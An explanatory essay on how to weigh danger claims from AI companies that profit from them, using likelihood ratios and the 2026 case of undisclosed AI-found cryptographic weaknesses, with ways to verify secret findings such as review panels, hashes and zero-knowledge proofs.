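The forecasters who followed the Active Site trial put the chance of a catastrophic human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.2%. Suppose that AI accounts for a tenth of that chance, that a rule would prevent half of AI's share, and that the outbreak would do $1 trillion of damage. The rule would then be worth up to $100 million a year. Requiring incident reports from a few companies would surely cost less. A licensing system that delayed every new model by several months could cost much more, since Anthropic alone took in $100 million about every thirteen hours in the third quarter of 2026.

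This result depends heavily on the invented shares and on the size of the harm. For someone who counts human extinction as a possible harm, almost any rule passes unless the probability of extinction is tiny. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, object that nobody has past data to estimate that probability from, so the calculation cannot settle the argument about the most expensive rules.

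## How to weigh a danger claim from a company that gains by it

To judge whether a law is worth the burden it imposes, we need to estimate how likely the harm is, and often the best-informed source is a company that gains if people believe in the danger. That gain doesn't make the company's claim false, just as a smoke alarm maker's profits don't make fires less real. But the company might announce a danger whether or not it exists, so its announcement is weaker evidence than the same words from someone with nothing to gain.

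### How much a company's word is worth

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It compares how often the evidence would turn up if a claim were true with how often it would turn up if the claim were false:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is false)

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model has a dangerous hacking skill. The company would announce the skill 90% of the time if it were real and 60% of the time if it were not. The announcement is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the skill is real, which raises the probability only to 60%. If a company with no reason to exaggerate would announce a real skill just as often but a false one only 5% of the time, its announcement would raise the probability to about 95%.

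Outside tests can add much more. Each test in this table comes after the announcement, and the odds take both into account.

| What the reader learns | Chance if the skill is real | Chance if it is not | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company announces the skill | 90% | 60% | 3 to 2 |
| An independent tester also finds it | 80% | 10% | 12 to 1 |
| A tester who depends on the company for access finds it instead | 80% | 40% | 3 to 1 |
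| The company hires three independent testers and publishes one success | 99% | 27% | 5.5 to 1 |

The independent test is worth so much because the company's motive doesn't affect it. A tester who needs the company's permission to examine the next model may decide borderline cases in the company's favor. In the table, that raises the rate of false confirmations from 10% to 40% and removes most of the test's value. In the last row, every tester is honest, but the chance that at least one of three tests gives a false confirmation is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. Readers therefore need to know how many tests a company commissioned as well as what the published one found.

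Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the test could have gone wrong independently of the announcement. An outside team that only rereads transcripts the company chose adds little evidence, and a catalogue that repeats the company's report adds none.

People can also accept the same evidence and still disagree. After the announcement and the independent test, a sceptic who started at odds of 1 to 9 reaches 12 to 9, a probability of 57%, while the reader who started at even odds reaches 92%.

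An announcement deserves more weight when the company gives something up by making it. If announcing a danger meant giving up general sales of the model, as it did for Mythos Preview, the company would make fewer false announcements. If the rate of false announcements fell from 60% to 20%, the ratio would rise from 1.5 to 4.5.

### Six questions to ask

Nobody knows the actual percentages for any company. These questions help a reader judge whether the evidence could easily have appeared without a real danger, and whether the danger, if real, would matter.

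- **Compared with what?** Without a comparison, an impressive result may describe something a search engine or an older model could do.
- **How many false positives?** A program that flags every line of code will find every flaw. The number of correct reports means little without the number of wrong ones.
- **How much did people help?** Someone who picks the target, gives hints or throws away bad answers may have done the hardest part. If the model needs an expert beside it, the number of possible attackers is limited by the number of experts.
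- **Against what defences?** An attack that works on an undefended network may fail once somebody is watching, so the break-in that Hugging Face disclosed counts for more than a simulated one.
- **Who else could check?** A company that lets others test its claim risks embarrassment if the claim is wrong, so it has more reason to be careful.
- **What result would have counted against the claim?** If the company would have announced a danger whatever its tests found, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the announcement is worthless as evidence.

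A company also gains by calling its model safe, so the same questions apply to that claim, with small changes. Reflection's reassuring trial fails on the comparison because it had no group with only the internet. The question about false positives becomes how often the tests would have cleared a dangerous model, and the question about human help becomes how hard the testers tried to get the best out of the model. In Anthropic's 2025 trial of weapons planning, apparently no score could have reached the line for significant risk, so a score below it was no evidence of safety.

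Debunkings need the same scrutiny. Fort's small models seemed to match Mythos Preview until someone asked about false positives. Critics may also have money at stake. In November 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote about rumours that AI had found serious weaknesses in encryption, and one reader demanded that Aaronson's university dismiss him. The reader insisted that only quantum computers could threaten encryption. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Now It Can Be Told* that this critic was an investor in the quantum computing company D-Wave. A financial interest doesn't prove a claim false, whether it is this investment or Anthropic's share sale. The critic was wrong because better mathematics can also let ordinary computers break a code.

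### Weaknesses that nobody will name

Outsiders can answer hardly any of the six questions about the case those rumours led to. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. Two families of methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, protect most of the web. A large quantum computer could break both, so governments want people to switch to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics.

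On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that the discoveries were theirs (Anthropic, 2026). They said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the algorithms, and they will not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

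VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Google had made similar but more limited progress. VandeHei adds that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a separate notice, which Reuters could not immediately reconcile with the agencies' joint statement.

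Both descriptions could be accurate. P-256 is an elliptic curve that much of the internet uses, and the best publicly known attack on it with an ordinary computer takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. An attack that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps would be 268 million times faster, and cryptographers would call the curve broken. Yet a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. If another discovery improved the attack by the same factor, the machine would need about 80 minutes. An enemy can also record encrypted messages now and read them once a better attack exists, so secrets that must last for decades are at risk earlier than everyday messages.

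This example is invented, but its choice of curve follows public hints, which *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 was broken, in the cryptographers' sense. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves with ordinary computers. Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. The hints roughly agree, but they may all come from the same few briefings, so they should not count as three independent confirmations.

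The NSA's agreement is better evidence. Testing a model requires continued access to it, but mathematicians can check a written mathematical attack without the company's help. The NSA says it employs more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States. Still, it is not neutral. The three agencies reached their assessment "in consultation with these technology companies" and praised American leadership in AI in the same announcement. The NSA also breaks codes, and Soghoian asks whether it already knew of the weaknesses and kept them secret to exploit them. Nobody without access to classified information can answer that.

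Both companies have also moved up the date for switching their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, from several years away to the first half of 2027. Spending money on this protection sooner is some evidence that they believe their findings, though the government had been pressing for a faster switch since an executive order in June.

Experts told Geller on December 3 that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, 2026). That was a fair reply to people who thought it already had. But we can infer little from it about whether the secret findings are serious, because the public would have seen no evidence either way.

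In July Anthropic published an attack on a signature scheme called HAWK and an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, a standard cipher. The cryptographer Matthew Green discussed both results in public the next day, in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026). Nobody who wasn't briefed can do that for the December findings, because there is no named algorithm to defend, so nothing an outsider observes could yet count against the claim.

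### Whether to slow the research

The New York Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reports a request to pause and says it is unclear whether every company complied. The NSA has since pushed back on such reports and said it is not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The companies did not mention a pause in their joint statement.

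If the NSA did make the request, that is further evidence that the findings are real, because the agency would probably not try to stop work it considered baseless. The request would also be unwelcome to a company that had announced the danger as advertising.

Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the 2012 Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, wants companies to be careful about what they disclose but opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* that people can trust a cryptographic method only after many experts have tried and failed to break it. She also argues that mathematical discoveries cannot be kept inside one country or a few laboratories, so a pause would not stop an adversary from making them. She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, as Fortune disclosed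 beside the article. Her argument also serves the interests of OpenAI and Anthropic, which want to continue the research and quoted it approvingly in their statement.

The argument is strong against a long pause, since people will find the weaknesses sooner or later, but it is weaker against a short one. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work, and a pause would keep the companies from developing attacks that China could steal. A one-year pause might help if rivals were more than a year behind and defenders used the time to replace the vulnerable methods. If rivals were only a few months behind, it would mostly prevent defenders from learning which methods to replace first. Whether a short pause would help therefore depends on how far behind the rivals are, how well the companies can guard their findings and how quickly everyone else can replace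 the vulnerable methods. The companies and the NSA probably know more about the first two than they have told the public.

### Checking a finding that nobody can publish

There are at least four ways to check part of a secret claim, and people used all of them in 2026.

A company can show the finding to outside experts who agree to keep it secret and publish only their verdict. Anthropic did something close to this in November with a different discovery, a quantum attack on certain lattice problems, the mathematics behind some post-quantum standards. It briefed several cryptographers privately, and when it published the work on November 30, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, released its own analysis. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, reports that the panel found the attack would need more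 computation than known attacks and posed no practical threat to the standards.

Readers could check that verdict because the papers were public. A day later the security firm Trail of Bits reached the same conclusion in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026). Aaronson also saw no imminent danger but was more worried about the future, because researchers often find ways to speed up such algorithms.

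The panel members had interests of their own. Alessandro Chiesa and Giacomo Fenzi had just written Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) with the company's researchers. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM helped design the standards under review, which gave him a reason to want a reassuring answer. These ties are tolerable on a panel of 21 whose members' ties favor different answers, but a panel should list them next to its verdict.

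Secrecy about the December findings creates a worse problem. As Soghoian understands it, the people who know about them are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak. They depend on the companies and the government much as the tester in the table depends on the company, so we can't take their silence as agreement. Review by experts with security clearance would be more useful if they could publish a short verdict, including an unfavourable one, without anyone's permission.

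A company can also publish a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of a finding in advance, as Anthropic did for some of the flaws that Mythos Preview found. In November Charles Hoskinson, one of the people briefed on the lattice work, posted a hash of the title of Anthropic's paper so that he could later prove he had known it. According to Aaronson, Michael DeBono then used two AI models, Gemini and Fable, to guess plausible titles until one produced the same hash.

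Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding a long random string to the title before computing the hash. With 128 random bits, DeBono would have needed to try about 3.4 × 10³⁸ strings for each possible title. But a hash cannot show that a document is correct. Someone could publish hashes of ten contradictory predictions and later reveal only the one that came true, so it matters how many hashes a company has posted. OpenAI and Anthropic could safely publish one hash each for their reports on the weaknesses. Neither could then change its report undetected, and each could show that its report existed by the date it published the hash.

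A zero-knowledge proof goes further by showing that a claim is true while revealing nothing else. For example, you could prove to a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them to you again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls looked the same to you, you would guess correctly 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, your friend has overwhelming evidence that the colours differ but still doesn't know what colour either ball is.

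In March 2026 Google used a computerised version of this idea when it claimed to have a quantum algorithm that could break a form of elliptic-curve cryptography with only 1,175 logical qubits, the error-corrected units of a quantum computer. According to Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, the company consulted the US government and chose a zero-knowledge proof so that others could verify the claim without getting "a roadmap for bad actors".

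Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the firm exploited bugs in Google's software to forge a proof of a better result than Google's. Bischoff explains in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that the forgery "proved" an algorithm could break the encryption without one of the basic operations it needs, which is absurd. Google repaired the software, and its scientific claim survived. But for about two weeks, anyone who knew of the bugs could have "proved" a false claim.

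The algorithm did not stay secret for long either. PostQuantum reports that another researcher, Schrottenloher, publicly reconstructed it. It also cites quantum computing researcher Craig Gidney's criticism that announcing a hidden solution drew more attention to the problem than ordinary publication would have, and that knowing a solution exists makes it easier to find. The same objection applies to the December announcements, from which every government with a code-breaking agency could learn that there was something to look for.

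OpenAI and Anthropic could in principle support their findings with a zero-knowledge proof, because one exists for any proof that a computer can check. But they would have to state what they were proving, for example that a certain curve can be broken in fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and so far they have refused even to name an algorithm. If VandeHei is right that they have not yet cracked encryption, they also can't demonstrate their findings by breaking a full-strength key in public. They might be able to break a much smaller key that older methods cannot, but this would also reveal which algorithm they had attacked.

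A danger claim is simplest to check when the company publishes everything once the danger has passed. In July, *AI meets Cryptography 1* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) described seven bugs that an AI system had found in CIRCL, Cloudflare's experimental cryptography library. One let people completely bypass the access controls in a type of encryption. All seven had been fixed by then, so publishing the details did little harm. Chaliasos and Pham's company, zkSecurity, sells an AI auditing tool and so had a strong reason to exaggerate, but any programmer can test its claims by comparing the code before and after the fixes.

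A weakness in the mathematics of encryption takes much longer to repair. Cloudflare could correct its own library, but no single organisation can replace RSA or elliptic curves in every bank, phone and government office, and some old systems will never change. If OpenAI and Anthropic wait for everyone to switch, they may never publish. They could instead set a publication date now, perhaps a year or two after their own switch in 2027, and let an outside panel postpone it only if the panel makes its reason public.
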